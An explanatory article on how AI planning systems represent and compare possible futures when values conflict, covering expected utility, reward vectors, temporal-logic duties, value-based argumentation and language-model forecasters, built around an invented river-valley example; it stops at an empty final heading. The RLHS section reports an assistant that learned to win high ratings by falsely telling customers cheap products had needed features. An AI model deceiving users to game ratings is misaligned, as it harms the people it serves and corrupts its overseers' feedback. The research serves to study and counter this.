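# How AI systems can represent and compare possible futures when values conflict

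## The problem and a worked example

Planning with conflicting values means choosing among possible futures when the standard for judging them is in dispute. To plan, an AI system forecasts the results of each available course of action, scores them and takes the course that scores best. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Nowé, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) observes that most work in the field assumes either a single objective or a simple weighted sum of several. Many real decisions fit neither assumption. The system may be unsure which values are right, the people it serves may disagree, or its own actions may change the values by which people later judge it.

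In this invented example, a planning system must decide what to do with a river valley that floods. It can build a dam, which would bring power and irrigation but put the valley floor under water. It can restore the old wetland and give up most of the farmland. It can also carry out small works (low embankments, better drains and a replanted strip along the bank), either now or after several more years of floods.

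Three value structures bear on the choice. A value structure is any way of evaluating futures, such as a ranking, a set of duties or, as in this example, a numerical score. The three scores measure prosperity, nature and community continuity, each on its own scale from 0 to 100. Community continuity is the chance for the people now living in the valley to go on living there in something like their present way. The system also has a credence in each value structure, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that it is the right one to judge by.

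| Plan | Prosperity (credence 0.45) | Nature (credence 0.35) | Community continuity (credence 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Wetland | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Small works | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Late small works | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Each row is a score vector, the list of scores that one plan receives, and each score is an average over possible outcomes. Late small works scores lower than small works in every column, which makes it a dominated plan. None of the other three is dominated. The dam is best for prosperity and worst for nature. The wetland is best for nature and for the community, and worst for prosperity. Small works is neither best nor worst in any column. To choose among these three, the system needs a rule for combining the scores, and reasonable rules lead to different choices.

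### Branches, plans and expected reward

Planning researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process. Each state describes what is built on the river, how high the water is and how many people live in the valley at one moment. The actions are what the system can do in a state, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. A reward is a number assigned to each action in each state. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count, such as fifty years. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the valley reached that state. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how agents learn from reward, this assumption doesn't limit what can be modelled in principle, because a modeller can always include more of the past in the state.

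A branch is one complete course of events that may follow a choice. Planning papers call it a history or a trajectory. A plan is a rule saying what the agent does in each situation it may reach, and technical papers call it a policy. "Small works" in the table is therefore shorthand for something longer, such as: build the embankments now, raise them if the river tops them twice in five years, otherwise keep them in repair. One plan leads to many branches, because the agent controls its actions and not the weather. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state this formally: a plan and an environment together produce a probability distribution over histories. The probability of a single branch τ is the product of the chances along it,

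$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, π is the plan and T is the horizon. The standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected total reward:

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0\right]$$

The expected value is the total reward along each branch, multiplied by the probability of that branch and summed over all branches. Suppose that small works has only two branches. With probability 0.7 there is no great flood and prosperity is 60; with probability 0.3 there is a great flood and prosperity is 10. The average is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45, the figure in the table.

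Many planners also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If each step were a year, a benefit fifty years off would count for about three fifths of the same benefit today. The discount factor can therefore change the value a planner gives a slow-growing wetland a good deal. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that discounting has ethical implications because it sets how much priority the present has over the future, and they allow each ethical theory its own discount factor.

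If the system had only the prosperity column and knew the probabilities, it could compute the best plan. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, recall the classical result that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal plan that involves no randomising, and that dynamic programming will find it. Dynamic programming calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Both the result and the method depend on a single reward function, and the valley has three candidates.

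### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

Representing each value structure as a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, without numbers, works when every action has a certain result but fails under risk. *Values*, a page from a wiki on the theory of agents, gives a small example. Going left leaves the world as it is, while going right leads either to something better or to something worse. The ranking "better, same, worse" is complete, but it can't determine which way to go because it doesn't include whether the chance of the better outcome is worth the danger of the worse one.

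Ordinal scores, which record only the order of the outcomes, do not help, because any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows that when an agent averages such scores, the choice of numbers can change which gamble looks better. One gamble offers even chances of outcomes scored 2 and 4, for an average of 3. Another offers even chances of outcomes scored 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the top outcome's score from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

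An agent that faces risk needs cardinal scores, which show the distances between outcomes as well as their order. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive these distances from preferences between gambles. Judged by prosperity alone, the dam is the best plan in the valley and the wetland the worst, so we can score them 100 and 0. To score small works, we find the gamble between the dam and the wetland that is exactly as good as getting small works for certain. If that gamble has a 45 per cent chance of the dam, small works scores 45. The choice of 100 and 0 is a convention, but once it is made, preferences between gambles determine the scores in between.

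Why should an agent judge gambles by their average score at all? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer is a theorem about four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: of any two gambles A and B, the agent holds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of the same third gamble C does not change which of the two is better.
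- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so u and a·u + b (with a positive) represent the same preferences. The conditions restrict how the agent's preferences over gambles relate to one another, but they don't determine which outcomes are good.

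All four axioms have critics. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone who will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A can be led through the same trades until they run out of money. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would accept no chance of death for ten dollars, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Maurice Allais's paradox, from the early 1950s, is an objection to independence. Imagine a draw from a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many of them also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. The two choices differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second. Under independence, those tickets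 should not affect either preference, so nobody can consistently hold both. Yet people who do hold both seldom seem irrational, and a planner with a special concern for the worst branch would violate independence in a similar way.

Completeness, the assumption that every pair of outcomes can be compared, matters most when values conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether an agent must be able to compare making two more people literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Abel and colleagues conclude that, in AI, anyone who writes down a reward function has already assumed completeness, and so cannot express a goal on which happiness and justice, for example, have no common measure. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, which is different from finding them equally good.

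The step-by-step rewards of a Markov decision process require one more assumption, because the four axioms only give a score to a whole branch. Bowling and colleagues note that each step's reward could be defined as the change it makes to that score, but the agent might then have to remember the entire history to compute it. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step exists exactly when preferences also meet a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In the undiscounted case, suppose the agent faces even chances of two branches, and a further event will delay one of them by occurring at its start. The axiom requires the agent not to care which branch is delayed, even if it much prefers one branch to the other. Community continuity could easily fail this test. Thirty families leaving in one year is worse after ten years of departures than after ten quiet years, and no step-by-step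 reward can reflect that unless the state includes a count of past departures.

Cardinal scores let the system average within a column of the table, but not add across a row. Two people may rank three holiday destinations the same way and accept the same gambles among them, even though one loves the top choice and the other only dislikes it least. Similarly, the valley's scores don't show how much a point in one column is worth in another. Adding the scores as they stand gives the wetland 150 and the dam 140. Doubling every prosperity score changes no verdict about prosperity, since the unit was arbitrary, but it puts the dam ahead by 240 to 150. Any rule that adds the columns therefore needs a common scale, a unit in which scores from different value structures can be compared.

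### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

The probabilities in the table concern facts. Sometimes an agent knows the odds, as in a lottery; economists call this choice under risk. More often it must estimate them, as a mountaineer with good regional weather statistics must still judge how well they apply to a particular mountain on a particular day. Planning researchers model an agent that cannot see the true state of the world as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, called a belief state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Finding an exact solution is intractable for most models of any size, but it is clear what would count as one.

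Doubt about values does not respond to the same evidence as doubt about what will happen. If the system learned the date and height of every flood for the next fifty years, the averages in the table would change, but the system would have no particular reason to change the credences at the head of the columns. A good argument about what people owe to a landscape could change those credences without changing any forecast. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) separates the two kinds of doubt by representing a decision maker with a set of probability functions and a set of utility functions. Several probabilities can express a lack of confidence about what is likely, and several utilities can express a lack of confidence about tastes, perhaps because the decision maker has not had time to think them through.

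The best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, rules out treating "nature is the right standard" as one more unknown fact, with probability 0.35, and averaging as before. One of his axioms, State Neutrality, holds that learning which state of the world is actual never changes the ranking of outcomes. Learning that nature is the right standard would change it, by moving a drowned valley from the top to the bottom. A modeller can avoid violating the axiom by including moral worth in the description of each outcome, but then has to say how much worth by one standard equals how much by another, which again requires the missing common scale.

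### Doubt, disagreement and change

A single agent may accept that there is a right way to judge the valley but not know what it is. Moral philosophers study this as moral uncertainty, and Ecoffet and Lehman brought it into reinforcement learning. Their agent divides its credence among ethical theories, such as a utilitarian one, under which a lie that saves a life is right, and a rule-based one, under which lying is wrong regardless of the consequences. They also found a mismatch between the two fields. Philosophers usually have theories rank "options" that correspond to whole possible worlds, but a planning agent chooses only small actions, one after another, and each affects which moral choices it will face later.

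Disagreement between people is a different situation from uncertainty, since a farmer on the valley floor and a bird-watcher upstream may disagree while each is entirely certain. The question is then what the system owes each of them. Social choice theory addresses this question by studying voting and other ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Disagreement and uncertainty are easy to confuse in practice. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that an agent's credences might be set from its designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. But a survey measures how many people hold a view, not the probability that the view is correct. The 0.45 in the table needs a defence in terms of fairness if it is a share of residents, but evidence and argument if it is a credence.

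Multi-objective planning, a branch of computer science, has focused more on when the planner learns how to weigh conflicting values than on why they conflict. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes cases in which the user's utility function is available before planning, is uncertain or unknown at that point, or is never made explicit. The planner can collapse each score vector into one number at the start (scalarisation) only in the first case.

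Values may also change while the plan is running. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) briefly discusses this for agents that alternate between planning and acting. The weights on the objectives may shift from step to step, and the agent may have to plan for a step before it knows which weights will apply. The survey treats these weights as varying with time, but in the valley the plan itself may change them. A dam brings in workers and businesses, and in twenty years most residents may be people who came for the prosperity and never saw the meadows. Philosophers and economists who work on preference change and sequential choice have asked whose judgment should count, that of the people who live in the valley when the system decides or that of the people its decision will bring there.

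## Attaching values to possible futures

A planner can apply a value only if someone has written it in a form that the planner can check against a forecast. Researchers haven't agreed on a form, partly because they haven't agreed on what a value is. Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* examined 57 papers and found that authors often use the word without defining it. Those who define it mostly describe values as "abstract principles that guide behaviour". That definition doesn't settle whether a value measures an amount, forbids an act or ranks outcomes. Each of the main forms represents some values well and distorts others.

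### A number for each value

The reward vector is the form closest to ordinary planning. Each step receives a list of numbers, one for each value, instead of a single reward. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who cares about efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel. The planner scores a route by adding up the vectors of its road segments, entry by entry. Using more time or fuel makes the corresponding score more negative, so scores nearer zero are better. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a longer highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2.

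Neither route dominates the other, so the driver needs weights. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the city centre scores 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway scores 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver takes the highway, even though the city route is more efficient and efficiency matters more to them, because a large saving in fuel makes up for a small loss of time. As with the valley's scores, the result depends on the units. If time were measured in units half as long, the same weights would favour the city centre.

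Reward vectors are good at expressing amounts, and they let the planner forecast first and settle the trade-off later. But they are a poor way to express prohibitions, because in any weighted sum, enough of one value will outweigh any loss of another. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) points out that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which few people believe. Giving deaths their own entry postpones the choice of exchange rate, but anyone who later adds the entries has to choose one.

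### Steps that promote or demote a value

It is often clear that an action harms privacy but not by how much. Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, therefore do without amounts. They start from a transition system, which is a map of states joined by actions, and label some of the steps as promoting or demoting a value. Their example is a robot that has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. It has three plans:

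- It can cut through the neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy.
- It can take the normal path, which promotes privacy, and then cross the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes safety.
- It can take the normal path and use the crosswalk, which promotes both privacy and safety, but then it has to step through water, which demotes its own good condition.

The robot ranks safety first, good condition second and privacy last. Each value a plan promotes gives an argument for the plan, and each value it demotes gives an argument against it. Arguments for different plans conflict, and so do arguments for and against the same plan. In any conflict, the argument based on the less important value fails. Under these definitions, the robot should use the crosswalk, because safety outranks both the objection about the water and the privacy argument for crossing elsewhere.

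A small change to the ranking leaves the robot with no plan. If good condition comes first and safety second, the water rules out the crosswalk, the danger rules out crossing elsewhere, and the garden route has no argument in its favour because it promotes no value. A robot that still has to fetch the medicine would need another rule.

The labels also don't show how large or how likely an effect is. A step that splashes the robot gets the same label as one that ruins it, and every action in the model has a single certain result. If one step of a plan promotes safety and another demotes it, the plan gets both labels, and nothing shows which effect is larger. In the valley, small works and late small works would probably get the same labels, although small works scores higher in every column of the table.

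### Values that apply to a whole branch

Some values can't attach to single steps because they concern how one step relates to another. One example is "a promise once made is kept". Suppose two branches reach the same state in year ten, with the same river, buildings and people. In one branch the planning system promised new land in year three to a farmer on the valley floor but never provided it, and in the other it made no promise. A reward that depends only on the present state must score year ten identically in both. Attaching the reward to the act of promising doesn't help, because in year three the promise is neither kept nor broken.

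Linear temporal logic can express this value directly. It adds operators for time, such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), to the usual "and", "or" and "not". A formula in this logic is true or false of a whole branch. The promise becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{promise}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{keep})$$

which means that at every step, if the agent makes the promise, it keeps it then or later. Because the branch stops at the horizon, a promise still open at that point counts as broken, even if the agent would have kept it a year afterwards.

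The other solution is to record the past in the state, as the last section did for departing families. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) also does some of this. In its example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds someone blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The state includes the facts "delayed", "annoyed" and "dangerous", which record what the robot has done. The robot's most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. If prompt delivery ranks below both, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the designer can move promptness up to second place, and the robot then sounds the horn, except near the theatre.

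In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker show how much the order of priority can matter. In their example, a childcare robot shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth, and ranks its values in three levels. The top level contains two formulas, one requiring that Adam ends up with a toy and the other that Beth does. The second level requires that nobody ever takes a toy from someone else, and the third that both children end up with the same number of toys. The robot compares two branches at the top level first. If one branch satisfies every formula the other does and at least one more, it is better. If both satisfy the same formulas, the robot moves down a level.

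With two toys, the robot can satisfy every value by giving each child one. With only one toy, it can't satisfy them all, and its best option is to give the toy to one of the children. If the top and bottom levels are swapped, its best option is to keep the toy, so that the children are equal with none each. The original order doesn't determine which child should get the toy. A branch where Adam has it and a branch where Beth has it satisfy different sets of top-level formulas, and neither set contains the other, so the branches are incomparable. If the robot counts satisfied formulas instead, it can compare any two branches, and these two tie, but counting assumes that all formulas at a level matter equally.

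Temporal formulas can express duties that restrict actions, such as "nobody takes a toy", and desired end states, such as "both have the same number". Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two given plans is fast, and that checking whether any better plan exists belongs to the same class of very hard problems as classical planning. The main weakness of the formulas is that each is either true or false, so expressing "the more meadow the better" would take a long series of thresholds such as "at least half the meadows survive". The formulas also have no probabilities. When a robot doesn't know what other agents will do, Grandi and colleagues have it compare plans by their best or worst possible branch rather than by an average.

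### Duties and utilities in one planner

Kolker and colleagues set out to handle utilities and duties together. They replace the reward function with a more general object, the moral consideration, which has five parts:

- a type of moral worth, meaning the kind of information that the consideration uses
- a judgement function, which gives the worth of each step
- an aggregation function, which combines the worth of the possible next steps, their probabilities and the worth expected afterwards into one estimate
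- a preference relation, which ranks one worth above another
- a consistency test, which decides whether two worths are close enough to count as the same, so that the planner can tell when its estimates have stopped changing.

For a utility, the worth of each branch is a number, and the aggregation is the expected value. For an absolute duty not to break the law, the worth of each branch is either "broken" or "not broken", and the aggregation gives "broken" if any branch with a nonzero probability contains a breach.

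Suppose that a law in the valley forbids letting water into inhabited houses, and that small works would break it only in a great flood. The planner evaluates the plan in the same way for both considerations, and gets an expected score of 45 for prosperity, as before, and "broken" for the duty. If better embankments cut the chance of a great flood reaching the houses to one in a million, expected prosperity would probably rise, but the result for the duty would still be "broken". In a realistic model of a river, almost every plan carries some such chance, so an absolute duty may rule them all out and be no help in choosing between them. The format would also allow a less strict duty whose worth is the probability of a breach.

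This generality requires an assumption about how the values of individual steps combine. The planner works backwards from the horizon, so a better next step followed by a better future must always make a better whole. Expected utility meets this condition, but some ideas of fairness don't, because they make the value of one step depend on earlier ones. For example, a grant to the upstream farms this year may be fair only if the downstream farms received theirs last year.

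### Arguments and audiences

In all of these forms, values attach to events, but they can also attach to arguments about what to do. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* starts with a dispute over income tax. One person wants to raise it to promote equality, and another opposes this because they think enterprise should be rewarded. The two arguments conflict, but neither person has to withdraw theirs, because each can agree that the other has a point and still rank the two values differently.

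The framework has a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which others, and a value for each argument. An audience is a ranking of the values by importance. An attack defeats its target unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's, so attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed. To find what an audience should accept, we accept every argument that nothing defeats, discard the arguments that those defeat, and repeat with what remains. Bench-Capon shows that this gives a single answer as long as the audience ranks all the values and no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

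Here are three invented arguments about the valley:

| Argument | Value | Attacks | Accepted if community ranks first? | Accepted if prosperity ranks first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam: build it at the lowest cost, because cheap power would enrich the district | Prosperity | Payments | No | Yes |
| Homes: flooding the valley would end the way of life of the families there | Community continuity | Dam | Yes | Yes |
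| Payments: pay the families to move to town, because they would earn more there | Prosperity | Homes | Yes | No |

Homes attacks Dam because it gives a reason against flooding. Payments attacks Homes because people who would do better elsewhere lose less by leaving. Dam attacks Payments because building at the lowest cost leaves no money for payments. If we ignore the values, this circle of attacks has no solution. For example, if we accept Homes, we must reject Dam, but then nothing stops Payments from defeating Homes.

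An audience that puts community first ignores the attack on Homes by Payments. It accepts Homes, which defeats Dam, leaving nothing to defeat Payments. The valley stays dry, and families who want to leave get help. An audience that puts prosperity first ignores the attack on Dam by Homes. It accepts Dam, which defeats Payments, leaving nothing to defeat Homes.

Both audiences accept Homes. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is accepted under every ranking of the values, and subjectively acceptable if it is accepted under only some. He proves that whenever three arguments attack each other in a circle and exactly two of them share a value, the third is objectively acceptable. Everyone has to accept such an argument, but they can still choose different plans. One audience accepts that the dam would end a way of life and still builds it, because it ranks prosperity higher.

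Finding such arguments is hard in general. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, report earlier proofs that deciding whether an argument is acceptable under every ranking is co-NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is acceptable under at least one is NP-complete. For problems in these classes, every known general method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Trying every ranking soon becomes impractical, since ten values have 3,628,800 possible rankings and twenty have more than two quintillion. Kim and colleagues prove that both questions stay hard even when no more than two arguments share a value. The questions become easy if the arguments also split into two groups with no attacks within either group.

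It is also hard to guess from a ranking of values which arguments will be acceptable. In an example from Kim and colleagues about a city development, there are two arguments each about sustainability, economics and traffic. Both traffic arguments are acceptable under all six possible rankings. One of the sustainability arguments is acceptable only when traffic ranks first, economics second and sustainability last. The other sustainability argument attacks it, and only an economic argument can defeat that attacker. The economic argument needs a traffic argument to defend it. Ranking a value higher can therefore leave one of its own arguments without the support it needs.

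### Where the rankings come from

None of these forms determines which values the planner should include or how to rank them. Most of the technical work leaves these decisions to other people. Morgan and Wyner assume that the relevant stakeholders have already decided on the values, and Kolker and colleagues give the choice of moral theories to whoever must approve the system before its release, such as owners, regulators or the people it affects. In their model, stakeholders can also give two theories the same rank if they have no preference between them or don't know which is right.

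Stakeholders who rank values differently need a way to combine their rankings. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) imagine three experts considering a ban on diesel cars. Each expert ranks four values, and a value gets three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Economic viability gets 7 points, social fairness 5, environmental responsibility 4 and infrastructure efficiency 2. None of the three experts holds the resulting ranking. The group could instead vote separately on whether each argument defeats the one it attacks. Lisowski and colleagues prove that, for voting rules with certain natural properties, the result may not fit any ranking of the values, so the group could not justify its position by saying which values it puts first.

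A different approach is to infer people's values from what they do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call this value-system learning and divide it into two tasks. The first is to learn what each value means in a given setting. Experts compare pairs of branches and say how much better one is than the other by that value alone, and a neural network finds rewards that fit their answers. The second is to learn how much each value matters to a particular person. They do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function under which the person's observed choices are best.

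The method assumes that everyone shares the same understanding of each value, that people choose rationally according to their values, and that their overall judgement is a weighted sum of those values with no negative weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it in two simulations. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism against saving as many lives as possible. The method recovered the weights of the simulated firefighters to within 0.002, and the learned value systems ranked more than 99 per cent of random pairs of branches correctly.

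In the other simulation, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced their routes perfectly but often got their weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes. The error hardly matters for predicting the driver's next trip, but it could matter a great deal if the fastest roads became the ones where cars use the most fuel.

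These results are encouraging for the algorithm but provide little evidence about people. The simulated agents followed weighted sums, as the method assumes, and in the second task the researchers gave the method the agents' complete plans instead of a sample of their choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results would carry over to real data. The method could go wrong in the valley, for example. Averaging the score vectors of the dam and the wetland gives 50, 50 and 45, which is at least as good as small works in every column. So with any positive weights, either the dam or the wetland scores higher than small works. A resident could understandably prefer small works because it does badly by no one's standard, but the method would have no weights to represent that preference.

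## Language models as forecasters and judges

A value structure evaluates branches, which a forecasting model must first generate. In the planners described so far, someone wrote that model by hand, listing the states and the results of each action. Nobody has such a model for most real decisions. The valley's future, for example, depends on farmers, insurers and the town downstream as well as on the river. A language model, a program trained to continue text, can fill part of this gap because its training text includes many accounts of what happened after people built dams, moved villages or changed laws.

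### Building branches out of text

The basic procedure has four steps. For the valley, a language model would first propose actions, such as building the dam or raising the embankments. It would then predict events that could follow each action, such as a factory opening near the new power supply. Next, it would extend each branch by predicting what could follow those events. Finally, the same model or another one would score each finished branch on prosperity, nature and community continuity. If every event has three possible successors, five rounds of prediction produce 243 branches for each action, so the planner has to drop most of them.

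*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this procedure to make a chatbot's advice safer. A forecaster reads a user's request and the chatbot's draft answer, then predicts what could happen if someone took the advice. It rates the likelihood and severity of each event as low, medium or high, and labels its time frame as days, months or years. It stops at a fixed depth, or earlier if all the new events are unlikely. The system then picks the most likely and most severe events, lists the groups of people they would affect, and generates a comment on how each group would fare. The chatbot uses these comments to rewrite its answer.

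This method doesn't give an expected value, because a label such as "medium" can't be multiplied along a branch. It can identify that a dam might fail, but it can't help anyone decide whether the electricity is worth a 2 per cent chance of failure.

Sun and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks and had the language model GPT-4o compare the rewritten answers with those from rival methods. The strongest rival overall was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With Vicuna, a small open model, as the chatbot and GPT-4o-mini as the forecaster, the rewritten answers beat debate in 92 per cent of comparisons on AdvBench, 76 per cent on SafeRLHF and 54 per cent on WildGuardMix. When GPT-4o-mini was both chatbot and forecaster, the figures were 99, 61 and 50 per cent. The rewritten answers lost 39 per cent of the WildGuardMix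 comparisons in that second setup, and with only 100 prompts the gap between 50 and 39 per cent could be due to chance.

Forecasting before every answer is slow, so Sun and colleagues also trained the chatbot to produce the rewritten answers directly. They trained it on 12,000 prompts using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. They report that the trained chatbot won more often than it lost against chatbots trained with two standard kinds of feedback. Many comparisons were ties, including 61 per cent of those on AdvBench against a chatbot trained on its own criticisms.

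GPT-4o judged the answers safer, but that doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. When Sun and colleagues classified the errors in the forecasts, 72 per cent concerned cause and effect and only 1 per cent were factual mistakes. This is a problem for planning, which depends on knowing what an action will cause. They also gave the system a request based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, without names or dates, and it predicted an official investigation and a public outcry. But the scandal is famous, so the model may have drawn on accounts of it in its training text.

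A good forecast doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In one reported failure, a user planning a robbery asked how long the getaway driver should wait. The system predicted the harm to the neighbourhood reasonably well, but its rewritten answer urged the user to reconsider and then recommended keeping the driver's wait as short as possible.

### Showing evaluators the outcome first

Forecasts can also help the people who rate a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Evaluators usually give their ratings right after the conversation, so they have to guess how well the advice will turn out, and the assistant's own words can influence that guess. For example, a customer who wants an 8K television will be pleased if the assistant falsely says that a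 cheap one has 8K, and may not discover the error until it arrives.

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) add a simulation before the rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A world model, which predicts what actions lead to, then supplies the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K. The evaluator rates the assistant only after that.

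In the main experiment, the assistant could see the features of three products and the customer could not. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature they needed. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. A customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 would have a utility of 0.67.

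In the baseline, which used the same training but with immediate ratings, a small assistant, Llama-2-7B, received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. The assistant had learned to please customers while selling them the wrong products. When it was trained with simulated outcomes instead, its rating was only 0.41, but its true utility rose to 0.18.

Those customers and evaluators were language models, so Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, using assistants built on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant after making their decision and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

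| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. This result is stronger evidence than a language model's opinion of which answer is safer, because people made the decisions and the researchers could calculate how good each one was.

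Shopping is an easy case, however, because the outcome depends on a product feature that the researchers already know, and everyone agrees that a television without the required feature is a bad purchase. An evaluator of the valley plans could read a simulated account of life there in 2050, but nobody could check it, and evaluators with different values would still rate it differently. Simulated outcomes also wouldn't stop an assistant from earning better ratings by changing what people want.

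### Plans that work only inside the model

To find out how far a planner can trust the branches it imagines, researchers need a world where they can check those branches. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A rules engine can compute the exact result of any set of orders, including orders that nobody gave in a real game.

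In the first test, the models predicted the next board. Qwen3-8B, an open model trained further on 20,000 examples from recorded games, got the whole board right 65 per cent of the time when it received every player's orders. Its accuracy fell to 21 per cent when it received only one player's orders, which is all a real planner would have. The accuracy of GPT-6-Sol, a commercial model without the extra training, fell from 41 to 8 per cent.

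More data helped the models learn the rules but did little to help them anticipate the other players. With 16 times as many training examples, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved from 60 to 88 per cent when given all the orders, but only from 20 to 25 per cent when given one player's orders.

Ni and colleagues then tested whole plans from 500 starting positions. DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, chose the orders for all seven players, and the language models only predicted the boards. A plan succeeded if the player had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. DipNet's orders succeeded 65 per cent of the time when it played in the engine. The researchers also had DipNet play on the boards each language model predicted, then replayed those orders in the engine.

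| Language model | Orders it received | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | One player's | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6-Sol | One player's | 84% | 40% |
| GPT-6-Luna | One player's | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Every player's | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Every player's | 41% | 41% |

The models greatly overestimated the plans' success when they had to imagine what the other players would do. When they were given everyone's orders, neither model in the table overestimated success by more than five points. The optimism therefore seems to come mainly from the models' failure to foresee what opponents will do.

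The replay was a harsh test because it used a fixed list of orders. The player couldn't respond when the real board turned out differently, and any order that was illegal on the real board had no effect. A plan that adapted would probably have done better than 42 per cent, but the forecasts were still wrong about these particular orders. The test was also lenient, because the opponents followed a fixed program and never learned from the player's behaviour.

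A language model might describe the valley's reservoir accurately but overlook how people would respond to it. Landowners might sell early, or the town downstream might go to court over the water. Ni and colleagues recommend planning for a range of actions others might take instead of relying on a single prediction. For the dam, that would mean forecasting one branch where the town sues and another where it doesn't, and giving each a probability.

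### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

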